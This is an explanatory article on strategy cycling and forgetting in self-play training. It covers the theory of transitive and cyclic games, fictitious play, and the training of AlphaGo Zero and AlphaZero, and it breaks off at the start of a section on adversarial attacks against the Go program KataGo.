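# Strategy cycling, forgetting and league training in AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and AlphaZero

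## How self-play training works, and how it cycles and forgets

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, in this case for winning. Training changes the program's policy, which is the rule that turns what a player observes into actions. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network. The AI company DeepMind used self-play for AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, and OpenAI used it for OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2. DeepMind also built a more elaborate form of self-play for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy video game StarCraft II.

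A learner gets little out of games that it always wins or always loses, because small changes in its play don't change the result. Self-play solves this problem by using a copy of the learner as the opponent, which is always available and exactly as strong as the learner. But the opponent changes whenever the learner does, so training has no fixed standard to measure progress against.

### The loop

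One round of self-play has three steps.

1. Play: the current policy plays a batch of games with a copy of itself in the other seat.
2. Update: the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that choices which led to wins become more likely.
3. Replace: the updated network takes over the other seat too, and the next round begins.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat the update as a black box that takes a policy and an opponent and returns a policy that does better against that opponent by some margin, if it can find one. The black box can be any learning algorithm. At its limit, it returns a best response, the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Self-play runs this update repeatedly, each time with the newest policy as the opponent.

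In most reinforcement learning, the reward curve is the first thing an engineer looks at. In pure self-play, it stays flat whether or not the policy is improving. Let P(v, w) be the probability that policy v beats policy w, counting a draw as half a win, and let φ(v, w) = P(v, w) − ½ be v's edge. One player's win is the other's loss, so swapping the players flips the sign: φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). When v plays itself, φ(v, v) must equal its own negative, so it is zero and the win rate is one half, however strong v is. Where moving first helps, this holds on average over both sides. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the average reward is therefore zero throughout training.

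A policy playing a copy of itself has a win rate of one half, but it can still learn because the update depends on the slope of the win rate, not its level. The algorithm holds the opponent fixed and estimates how the result would change if the learner's weights changed slightly. Some of these changes would raise the win rate against the current copy, but whether they also help against other opponents depends on the game.

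### Transitive and cyclic games

A game is transitive if every policy can be given a rating f such that the payoff to policy v against policy w is the difference between their ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In such a game, the best policy is the same whichever opponent is used for training, and a policy that beats its predecessor also does better than that predecessor against every other policy.

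The Elo rating, familiar from chess, rests on a slightly looser version of the same idea. Each player gets one number, fitted so that rating differences predict win rates:

P(v, w) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_v − R_w)/400))

Under this formula, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Balduzzi and colleagues call games of this sort monotonic. Players can still be ranked in a single order of strength, but the win rate flattens as the gap widens. They argue that self-play suits exactly these games, because the curve is flat against a much weaker opponent and the learning signal vanishes, while an equally strong opponent keeps the learner on the steep part of the curve.

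The other extreme is the cyclic game, in which every policy's edge, averaged over all opponents, is zero, so its gains against some opponents are offset by losses against others. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

Few real games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game (both players have the same options, and one's gain is the other's loss) is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. They give each policy v a rating f(v) equal to its average edge over all opponents. The differences f(v) − f(w) form the transitive part. Subtracting them from φ leaves a remainder that is cyclic because it averages to zero for every policy.

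Suppose policy A beats B in 85% of games, B beats C in 85%, and C beats A in 55%. Averaged over all three opponents, including a copy of itself, A wins 60% of games, B 50% and C 40%. Measured relative to a 50% win rate, their ratings are +0.10, 0 and −0.10. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the results, which gives A an edge of 0.10 over B, B an edge of 0.10 over C, and A an edge of 0.20 over C. The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle, with an edge of 0.25 for A over B, B over C, and C over A. For A against C, the two parts add up to 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, which matches A's 45% win rate. Ranking by average win rate puts A first and C last, even though C beats A in most of their games.

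The theorem's split into transitive and cyclic parts depends on which population of policies is averaged over and on how one policy's edge over another is measured. If Elo's formula holds exactly, the logarithm of the odds is purely transitive, but the win rate minus one half has a small cyclic part, even though the stronger policy in any pair wins more often than not. A nonzero cyclic part therefore doesn't prove that there is a strategy cycle, meaning a set of strategies in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Showing that requires checking the payoff table, which lists every player's win rate against every other.

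### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose the first policy always plays rock, and each update returns the best response to the latest opponent. The second policy plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor in every game, but after three updates the learner is back where it started. Training is said to cycle when it moves round a strategy cycle like this without making the learner stronger overall.

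Ratings can hide this cycling. In a softened version of rock-paper-scissors, each move beats the move it normally defeats in only 70% of games, and each self-play update switches to the move that beats the current one. An engineer who compares each version with the one before sees a 70% win rate every time, which the Elo formula converts to a gain of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. After ten updates, these gains add up to about 1,470 points, which implies that the newest version should beat the original about 4,800 times for every loss. But the tenth update plays paper, which beats the original rock in only 70% of games, just as the first update did. The ninth update had returned to rock, and the eleventh plays scissors, which loses to the original in 70% of games.

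If every version plays every other, they all get the same rating and the false climb disappears. But equal ratings imply an even result in every pairing, while the true results are 70 to 30, so a single rating per player cannot represent a strategy cycle.

Self-play needs a different measure of progress, and game theory provides one called exploitability. A Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a strategy for each side, possibly randomised, such that neither side can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move at random with probability one third. The exploitability of a policy is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it, beyond the value of the game (the result under equilibrium play, which is zero in a symmetric game). With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the even mixture has an exploitability of 0, and "always rock" has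 an exploitability of 1. Every policy in the sequence above also has an exploitability of 1, so by this measure self-play made no progress from the first update on.

Neural networks change strategy in small steps rather than jumping from rock to paper. Balduzzi and colleagues define the disc game, in which one can check whether these steps lead to the equilibrium. Each policy is a point in a disc, and the edge of policy v = (v₁, v₂) over policy w = (w₁, w₂) is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. A policy beats those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. The point at the centre ties with every policy and is the equilibrium.

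When self-play takes small gradient steps in this game, the learner circles clockwise, because the gradient at v, with a copy of v as the opponent, points at right angles to v's position. Each new version beats the last, but the learner's results against the very first version improve for a quarter of a turn, worsen for the next quarter, and are losses for the following half turn. A straight step at right angles to the radius also ends slightly further out, so the learner drifts towards the rim. Exploitability in this game is proportional to the distance from the centre, so the policy becomes more exploitable despite beating each predecessor.

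### Fictitious play

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves, weighted equally, and not just to the latest one. Brown (1949) presented it in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a report for the RAND Corporation, as one of several step-by-step procedures for solving a game written out as a table of payoffs. It is the one that lasted, and Brown published it under the name fictitious play in 1951.

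In rock-paper-scissors the procedure is easy to follow. If both players start with rock and break ties by repeating their last move, they make the same choice in every round, so one set of counts describes both. After one rock the best response is paper. It remains paper until the history contains enough paper for scissors to pay better, and so on. The runs grow steadily longer:

| Latest run | Rounds so far | Rock, paper, scissors played | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
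|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock, 1 round | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| paper, 3 rounds | 4 | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| scissors, 6 rounds | 10 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 | 1 |
| rock, 9 rounds | 19 | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 | 1 |
| paper, 12 rounds | 31 | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 | 1 |
| scissors, 15 rounds | 46 | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 | 1 |

The average of all play approaches the even mixture, but the latest move keeps going round the same cycle as before, only more slowly, and an opponent who knows it can win every game. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) states the general rule that the moves can settle only on an equilibrium without randomisation, which rock-paper-scissors lacks. If the averages settle, they settle on a Nash equilibrium, with or without randomisation.

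That they do settle in zero-sum games was Brown's conjecture, and the mathematician Julia Robinson proved it. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, tracks the gap between what the two sides could win by best responses to each other's average play. The gap is zero only at equilibrium. Her proof works by induction on the size of the payoff table and distinguishes two situations. If every row and column has been a best response at some point within a recent stretch of play, the totals cannot have drifted far apart, and the gap is small. If some row or column has not, play during that stretch was really play on a smaller table, where the result already holds. Put together, the average gap falls below any chosen threshold in the end. (Brown had the players update in turn, as Berger points out, while most later authors have them update at the same time. Robinson's proof covers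 both versions.)

The guarantee has three limitations. First, convergence is slow. In the table above, the average's exploitability shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes about 6,700 rounds, even though the game has only three moves. Robinson's bound for a payoff table builds on the bound for its smaller sub-tables, so it compounds as strategies are added. Second, the guarantee doesn't cover all games. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* describes a class of non-zero-sum games in which even the averages never settle. Third, each response must be a true best response, chosen from every strategy in the game, whereas a neural network in training finds, at best, an improvement near its current weights.

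Fictitious self-play applies this idea to neural networks. Training saves frozen copies of the policy, called past versions, and the learner plays against a uniform mixture of all of them. The stored set from which training draws opponents is called an opponent pool. AlphaStar's variant, prioritised fictitious self-play, weights past versions by the learner's win rate against each. However, the theory applies to the mixture, while engineers usually want a single network at the end. Using the mixture itself requires keeping all the versions and drawing one at random for each game.

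Balduzzi and colleagues tested how much this matters in two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly spreads ten coins over three areas, the higher bid takes each area, and whoever takes more areas wins. Differentiable Lotto is a related smooth game in which players place servers on a plane to attract customers. Given the same number of training calls, self-play did worst in both games, well behind training against the uniform mixture. But this test compared self-play's final policy with the other methods' whole populations. When the researchers kept every policy that self-play produced, it still came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, and slightly beat the uniform mixture in Blotto. So in Blotto, self-play had found useful policies throughout training but discarded them. Both games are small and were built to be cyclic, so the result is weak evidence of how large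 the effect is in chess or StarCraft.

### Cycling, forgetting and blind spots

Suppose a policy loses to some opponent. There are three quite different ways it can have got there, and they call for different repairs.

The example above shows cycling. The policy stopped playing the move that beats rock because it needed to beat a different move, and no single move beats all the others.

Forgetting means losing the ability to beat an opponent that the policy used to beat, because training no longer exercises that ability. This can happen even when nothing in the game prevents the policy from keeping the skill. For example, a chess policy might learn to refute a dubious opening. Because the refutation works, the copy it plays against learns at the same time to stop playing the opening, and training games no longer reach those positions. The policy uses the same weights for all positions, so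 later updates for other positions can erase the refutation, and the training reward doesn't reflect the loss.

A blind spot is a weakness the policy never learned to cover because training never presented it. No earlier version could beat an opponent that exploits it either, so the training record distinguishes blind spots from forgetting and cycling. If a past version did beat the opponent, the policy once had the ability and lost it through forgetting or cycling.

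Researchers can distinguish forgetting from strategy cycling by training one policy against all the old opponents that some version of the learner once beat. If the policy learns to beat them all, the abilities are compatible, and the learner forgot one it could have kept. If no policy can beat them all, the opponents belong to a strategy cycle.

The second half of the test follows from the minimax theorem, Robinson's starting point, which guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium. If no policy, randomised or not, beats every old opponent, then some mixture of those opponents is unbeatable on average. For each opponent in that mixture, there is a version of the learner that beat it. That version cannot beat the mixture as a whole, so it must lose to another member. A further version beat that member and must lose to another in turn. Because the list of opponents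 is finite, this chain of wins eventually returns to an opponent it has already passed, forming a strategy cycle.

In practice, the test is conclusive only when it succeeds. A failure may only mean that the network was too small or the training too short, and showing convincingly that no policy can succeed takes much more computation. Even a success doesn't show how the loss came about. Three weak strategies can beat one another in a ring while a stronger one beats all three, so the learner may have gone through a real cycle that it could have escaped. The test does show whether the loss was avoidable, which determines how to fix it.

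An opponent pool helps against forgetting because old opponents stay in the training games, so the policy keeps using the skills that beat them. It helps against cycling as fictitious play does, by improving the average policy more reliably than the latest one. It helps much less with blind spots, because the pool contains only policies that training has already produced. A payoff table computed from the pool has the same limit. As Balduzzi and colleagues note, someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is better, and a policy that looks dominated may always turn out to be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

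## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: self-play without an opponent pool

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned Go in three days by playing only against its best version so far. It then won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi, and it trained even more simply, with the newest network playing both sides of every game.

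Neither system had an opponent pool, so the choice of opponents did nothing to prevent cycling or forgetting. Yet *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly and "did not suffer from the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" that earlier work had led people to expect. The paper's evidence for this is weaker than the match results suggest, and the steady progress has several possible explanations.

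### Training on the output of a search

The network takes a board position s and produces two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result between −1 and +1. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations, one line of play at a time. Each of these lines, called a simulation, starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move a with the highest value of

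Q(s, a) + k · P(s, a) · √(total visits from s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and k sets how much the search explores. The search favours moves with high P at first and moves with high Q later. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the value in Q for every move that led there. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800.

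Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 5%. The search spends its early simulations on A, finds a strong reply a few moves further on, and A's average value drops. Later simulations go to B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the search gives it a probability of 75%.

After each game, the program stores every position with the search's probabilities π and the result z for the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

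l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² trains the value estimate to match the game results, and the term with π and p trains the network's move probabilities to match the search's. The last term keeps the weights small. In the example, the next network would give B a much higher probability, so its searches would start from a better guess and could spend more simulations on promising lines.

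The basic self-play loop makes a choice more likely if it led to a win against the current copy. AlphaGo Zero's network instead learns to copy the moves favoured by a search. The search improves on the network's first guess for both sides, using the same formula to pick moves that are good for whichever player is to move. A trick that works only because the current network tends to miss the right reply will usually fail once the simulations reach that reply, so an update is not simply a step towards a best response to a fixed copy. The search doesn't fully protect against such tricks, because the network guides both sides and a reply that it rates very low may get few visits or none.

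Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network playing its most probable move without search reached 3,055. Training games allowed much less time per move, so the gap was probably smaller in those games.

### The gate and the window of recent games

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's networks before using them to generate self-play games. Every 1,000 training steps, a snapshot of the network played 400 games against the best network so far. If the snapshot won more than 55% of them, it became the new best network and generated the next games, in batches of 25,000. Otherwise, the existing best network kept generating games while training continued from the newer weights.

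Silver and colleagues set the margin at 55% to avoid promoting a network on noise alone. A network exactly as strong as the one it would replace would win more than 220 of 400 games (55%) about 2% of the time. A true win rate of 55% corresponds to a gain of about 35 Elo points.

The gate offers some protection against a bad update but none against a strategy cycle, because each snapshot plays only the incumbent. In the softened rock-paper-scissors game described earlier, every new version wins 70% of its games against the previous one, so each would normally pass the gate and the learner would still go round the cycle.

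AlphaZero has no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a single network that is updated continually during training, with the latest weights generating all the games. In Go, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so removing the gate did no obvious harm. But AlphaZero had also trained on about four times as many games, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

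Training also drew on older games. For AlphaGo Zero, each update used 2,048 positions, sampled uniformly from the most recent 500,000 games. The researchers gave no separate window size for AlphaZero, but stated that any settings they didn't list were the same as AlphaGo Zero's. If so, the window covered very different amounts of training in the different runs:

| Run | Length | Training games | Window as a share of the run | Average time to play 500,000 games |
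|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 10% | 7 hours |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 1.7% | 17 hours |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 1.1% | 6 minutes |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 2.1% | 15 minutes |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 2.4% | 49 minutes |

This window contains positions from games that recent networks played against themselves. The current network learns from those positions but never has to beat the networks that produced them, so the window is not an opponent pool.

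### What DeepMind measured

The claim that AlphaGo Zero did not forget rests on a curve of Elo ratings. DeepMind had versions from different stages of training play one another at 0.4 seconds per move, then calculated each version's rating from the results. AlphaZero's curves come from similar tournaments at one second per move, and each includes an outside program for comparison. On these curves, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training, Elmo at shogi in under two hours, and AlphaGo Lee at Go after eight hours. DeepMind (2018) used the same kind of curve to announce the journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

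Neither the AlphaGo Zero paper nor the AlphaZero preprint reports the final network's win rate against each past version. The tournaments must have produced results for many pairs of versions, but the researchers published the fitted ratings without the payoff table used to calculate them.

A rising Elo curve can hide a loss to an old version. Suppose the newest version plays 20 past versions, all with the same rating, and beats each of them in 90% of games. Its rating will be about 380 points above theirs. If it loses 60% of its games against one of the 20, its average score falls only from 90% to 87.5%, and its rating falls by roughly 40 points. That drop would be hard to see on a curve that climbs by thousands of points. The curve does rule out a large drop in strength against most past versions, but it doesn't show that nothing was forgotten.

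Self-play can also inflate a program's rating. When Silver and colleagues rated the different AlphaGo programs, they included the matches against the human champions Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to counter this "self-play bias".

Matches against other programs avoid that bias. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws. These results are good evidence that training made the programs much stronger overall. But the matches cannot detect forgetting in the sense used here, because the opponents were not past versions of the learner.

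AlphaGo Zero changed its preferred corner openings several times during training. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, and at 47 hours it most often played a corner invasion also common among professionals. It later switched to a new variation. These changes could come from replacing weaker moves with stronger ones or from cycling between strategies. Games between the versions from those hours, starting from these corner positions, could help to distinguish the two.

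DeepMind came closer to testing retention in chess. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish from each of the 12 openings most popular among humans. It won convincingly from all of them, including any that it no longer chose by the end of training, so it hadn't lost the ability to play these common positions. The test didn't cover unusual positions, and researchers later found opponents that beat strong self-play Go programs by steering games into such positions.

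### Search, old games, noise and perfect information

DeepMind did not retrain the systems with one component removed at a time, so the published results can't show how much each component helped keep training steady, if it was steady. The main controlled comparisons in the AlphaGo Zero paper concern the network's architecture and the use of human games, not the source of opponents.

Search is a strong candidate because it can help during both training and play. In training, it supplies targets that have already survived some attempts at refutation. In play, it can recover moves the network has forgotten. In the earlier example of the dubious chess opening, the network may no longer suggest the refutation, but searching a few moves ahead may find it again. Silver and colleagues add that the search averages over many evaluations, so the network's individual errors tend to cancel out. However,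 errors that the network makes in every related position don't cancel, and an opponent would want to exploit those.

The window of recent games should slow forgetting, since the network keeps training on positions that the newest version might no longer reach. The network also imitates a mix of searches from several recent versions, which is a little like the averaging in fictitious play, but over a short period. If AlphaZero's chess run used a window of 500,000 games, the window would contain no examples of a skill that had dropped out of the training games an hour earlier.

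Random noise also keeps rare moves in the training games. At the start of each search, AlphaGo Zero mixes the network's move probabilities with random numbers:

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a).

The numbers η(a) are random probabilities that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. On an empty Go board, this setting puts most of the noise on about a dozen randomly chosen moves and leaves the others almost untouched. The search therefore tries some unlikely moves, though it can still reject the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero also chooses its first 30 moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts in the search. AlphaZero does so throughout its training games, and scales the noise to the number of legal moves in each game. A bad opening thus has some chance of reappearing, so the network can practise punishing it. Because the noise changes each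 move separately, it's unlikely to produce a strategy that requires a long series of odd moves.

Chess, shogi and Go are also games of perfect information, in which players take turns and both see the whole position. In principle, one can solve such a game by working backwards from the final positions, choosing the best move for each side at every step. The resulting equilibrium needs no randomisation, unlike the one in rock-paper-scissors. So in Go, a single network could aim for at least one policy that doesn't require it to hide its choices. Lookahead also suits these games because each position has a definite value that doesn't depend on hidden cards or simultaneous moves. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to games of this kind.

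Perfect information guarantees that an unexploitable policy exists, but not that training will reach it. Strategies that fall short of perfect play can still form cycles.

### The spinning top

Another possible explanation is that there are few cycles among strong strategies. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proposes that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents the strength of a strategy and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again towards the top. Under this hypothesis, players of middling skill can have very different styles that beat one another in cycles, while at the highest level style matters less and skill decides most games.

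If this is right, a learner that gets past the middle has little need for an opponent pool. But the middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

The proof uses moves as a code. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its choice of moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. With n bits, each of 2^n strategies can have its own number, and a table can specify which strategy should beat which. Each strategy encodes its number in its opening moves, decodes the opponent's number, looks up the pair in the table and plays to produce the required result. The table can be filled in any way, so it can contain one cycle through all 2^n strategies.

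On a Go board, the construction leaves the centre point empty and divides the other 360 points into two halves. Each player fills its own half, and the order in which it places its stones encodes its number. There are 180! possible orders, enough for more than 1,000 bits. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either resigns or plays the centre point and goes on to win, depending on the result in the table. A similar argument gives at least 36,000 bits for ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, where units can signal through tiny movements. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough to reproduce any table of 47 strategies.

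The theorem shows that perfect information doesn't rule out cycles. But it gives little information about the cycles a learner would meet, because the strategies in the proof spend almost the whole game exchanging code numbers and would lose to any competent player who ignored the code. The proof also doesn't establish that cycles become rare at the highest levels of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues rely on experiments for that part of the hypothesis.

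"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves a theorem about how large an opponent pool needs to be, but the theorem applies to a simplified model. In this model, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy beats all strategies in the layers below it. Cycles occur only within a layer. The number of strategies per layer grows from the top layer down to the largest layer, then shrinks. Training keeps a pool of fixed size, and each round replaces one member with a new strategy that beats every strategy in the pool.

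To be certain of reaching the top, training needs a pool at least as large as the widest layer, unless the pool's strongest member is already above that layer. In that case, the pool only needs to be as large as the strongest member's layer. A newcomer has to beat the strongest member, so it can't come from a lower layer. It can come from the same layer only if it beats every member of that layer already in the pool. This can't continue indefinitely in a layer no larger than the pool, so a newcomer must eventually come from a higher layer.

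For example, suppose rock, paper and scissors form one layer, below a single strategy that beats all three. With a pool of one, which is plain self-play, training can go round the cycle without end. If the pool contains rock and paper, scissors no longer qualifies because it loses to rock, and the only strategy that beats both is the one above. (The theorem would ask for a pool of three here. It gives a size that is always enough, not the smallest one that works.)

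AlphaZero's opponent was always a single network, so the theorem would apply to it only from a point where each remaining layer contained one strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search compensates for this, because a program that looks ahead starts with stronger strategies and never plays many of the weaker ones. They support this by calculating, for tic-tac-toe, the length of cycle that their coding argument guarantees among players who look ahead a given number of moves. The guaranteed length falls rapidly as the players look further ahead, but it is only a lower bound on the longest cycle, so this doesn't prove that the cycles themselves get shorter.

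Czarnecki and colleagues also estimate which part of the spinning top several systems had to explore, based on how simply each system chose its opponents. The estimate assumes that the spinning-top hypothesis is true and that each system ended up close to the best possible play, so it can't be evidence for the hypothesis. AlphaGo Zero's games suggest that it did pass through weak play. After three hours of training, it was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. The shape of the game might explain why its later training was stable, but something else must explain how it got through the middle of the top.

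### Tests on nine games

Real strategies don't fall into clean layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping for their experiments. They compute the Nash equilibrium of a payoff table and group the strategies with positive probability in that equilibrium into the top "Nash cluster". They then remove those strategies and repeat the process on the rest until none are left. A strategy that beats all the others forms a cluster of its own. A large cluster means that the equilibrium is a mixture of several strategies, so they use cluster size as a measure of cycling.

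The nine games were 3×3 and 4×4 Go, 3×3 Hex, 3×3 and 4×4 Quoridor, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses, Connect Four and StarCraft II. The researchers generated 2,000 players for each of the eight board games. Most looked ahead up to nine moves and played at random if the search didn't determine a move, and others tried to lose on purpose. A further 150 used Monte Carlo tree search with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations. Each setting had 50 versions with different random seeds. Every pair of players met twice, with each player moving first once. The researchers then removed players with identical results, leaving about 1,000 per game. For StarCraft II, they used the payoff table of 900 players from AlphaStar's league.

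In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. In Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing coins between areas, the clusters instead kept growing with strength, because the best play requires mixing over more and more strategies.

The researchers then tested pool size on the same payoff tables. They started with a pool of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with one that beat the pool on average. Training with a small pool cycled in every game except one built to follow Elo's formula exactly, where a pool of one was enough. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments. No pool was large enough in the disc game, where an even mix of opponents gives no strategy an advantage.

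Small pools failed in the experiments, while AlphaZero succeeded without a pool. One likely reason is that the experiments always select the weakest strategy that beats the pool, as a deliberately pessimistic stand-in for ordinary learning. A new strategy can then easily beat the current opponent without being stronger overall. AlphaZero's network imitates a search, which has no such preference for weak solutions. The experiments therefore don't show that AlphaZero needed a pool or explain why it could do without one.

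The sampled strategies are also a tiny and unusual selection. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies that differ in behaviour. The researchers tried to cover the whole range of strength, and acknowledge that their procedure doesn't sample uniformly. The procedure may itself help to create the narrow top. Players that search only a short way ahead make many random moves, so 50 random seeds produce 50 different players. In a small game, players that search nine moves ahead make far fewer random moves, so the seed matters less. Variety would then shrink as strength rises because of how the players were built, whatever the true shape of the game.

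The number of strategies sampled at each skill level also matters. Czarnecki and colleagues built an artificial game with 1,000 strategies, in which the payoff is the difference between two skill ratings plus random noise. Both the ratings and the noise are normally distributed, and the noise is equally strong at all skill levels. The result still looks like a spinning top, because most strategies have middling ratings and a little noise easily creates cycles among many nearly equal strategies. So a wide middle may only mean that the sample contains many middling players.

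For StarCraft II the researchers accept that they are looking at the shape of AlphaStar's league, which may differ from that of the game.

One test avoids sampling by using a small game with a single bit, a 0 or 1 that both players can see. The players take turns to flip it, leave it alone or guess its value, and a correct guess wins. With three turns each, there are only 161 strategies, so the payoff table includes them all. It still shows the spinning-top shape, with clusters of up to 40 strategies. The shape is therefore not always an artefact of sampling, though this evidence comes from a toy game that the researchers built to display it.

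### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between humans. Most of their data comes from the chess site Lichess, from which they sampled 120,000 games per month. They also used games from the Free Internet Chess Server.

A person's strategy is hard to infer from a few games, so the researchers divided the range of Elo ratings into narrow bands and treated each band as one strategy. The payoff between two bands is the average result of games between their players, balanced across the two colours. The researchers then computed Nash clusters and counted the three-way cycles that pass through each band.

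Both measures were highest for ratings between about 1300 and 1700, in every year and on both sites that Sanjaya and colleagues examined. Most players' ratings also fall in this range. They suggest that the many counter-strategies at this level may be one reason players get stuck there. They also repeated the pool experiment on their tables, and training converged with pools of 50 or more strategies, where 50 is about the size of the largest clusters.

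The peak between 1300 and 1700 could partly result from how the data is spread across ratings. If the sample contained no games between two bands, the researchers filled in the result that Elo's formula predicts, so the filled-in parts of the table cannot contain cycles. These gaps are probably concentrated at very high and very low ratings, which are rare. The middle of the table contains more real results, and chance alone can create some cycles there. Neighbouring bands are almost equally strong, so a few lucky games can put the weaker band ahead on average.

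A cycle between rating bands in this table is also hard to interpret, because each band mixes players with different styles, such as attackers, defenders and specialists in particular openings. Averaging over these players may hide cycles between styles. The measurement could therefore miss real cycles as well as count spurious ones.

Neither dataset includes play at the level at which AlphaZero did much of its training. Czarnecki and colleagues did not include chess among their nine games, and tested Go only on boards up to 4×4. The Lichess data covers human players, while AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four of its nine hours of chess training. The idea that chess and full-sized Go have few cycles near the highest level of play is therefore an extrapolation from small games and much weaker players.

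## KataGo: a weakness that self-play did not remove

KataGo allows a test on the full-sized Go board, at a level above the best human players. The programmer David Wu released it as open-source software in 2019, and volunteers now help to train it. It trains much like AlphaZero but learns faster because Wu added extra training targets, such as predicting which player will own each point on the board. Anyone can download its networks, including versions saved throughout training, and train an opponent against them.

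### Training an attacker against a frozen network

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. They call this program the adversary, and the KataGo network it plays against the victim. The victim is frozen, so the adversary has a fixed target and its training moves towards a best response. (AlphaStar's exploiter agents do a similar job inside the training run itself.)

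The adversary trains much as AlphaZero does, but it plays every training game against the victim and learns only from its own moves. When its search reaches the victim's turn, it uses the victim's network to predict the move. The researchers let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the weights.

A randomly initialised adversary would lose almost every game against a strong KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version that played without search. They switched to a later version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest network, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

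The first adversary they trained found a trick with the rules. It got KataGo to pass at a moment when the adversary was ahead on points, and then passed too, which ended the game. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and trained a second adversary from scratch. It found a different weakness, which also worked against KataGo with the block removed:

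| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network, the strongest in mid-2022, is already superhuman at somewhat more than 128 simulations. At 10 million, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Only 50 games were played at that setting, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be remarkable for an opponent that searches so little. Training the adversary took at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million.

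### The ring attack

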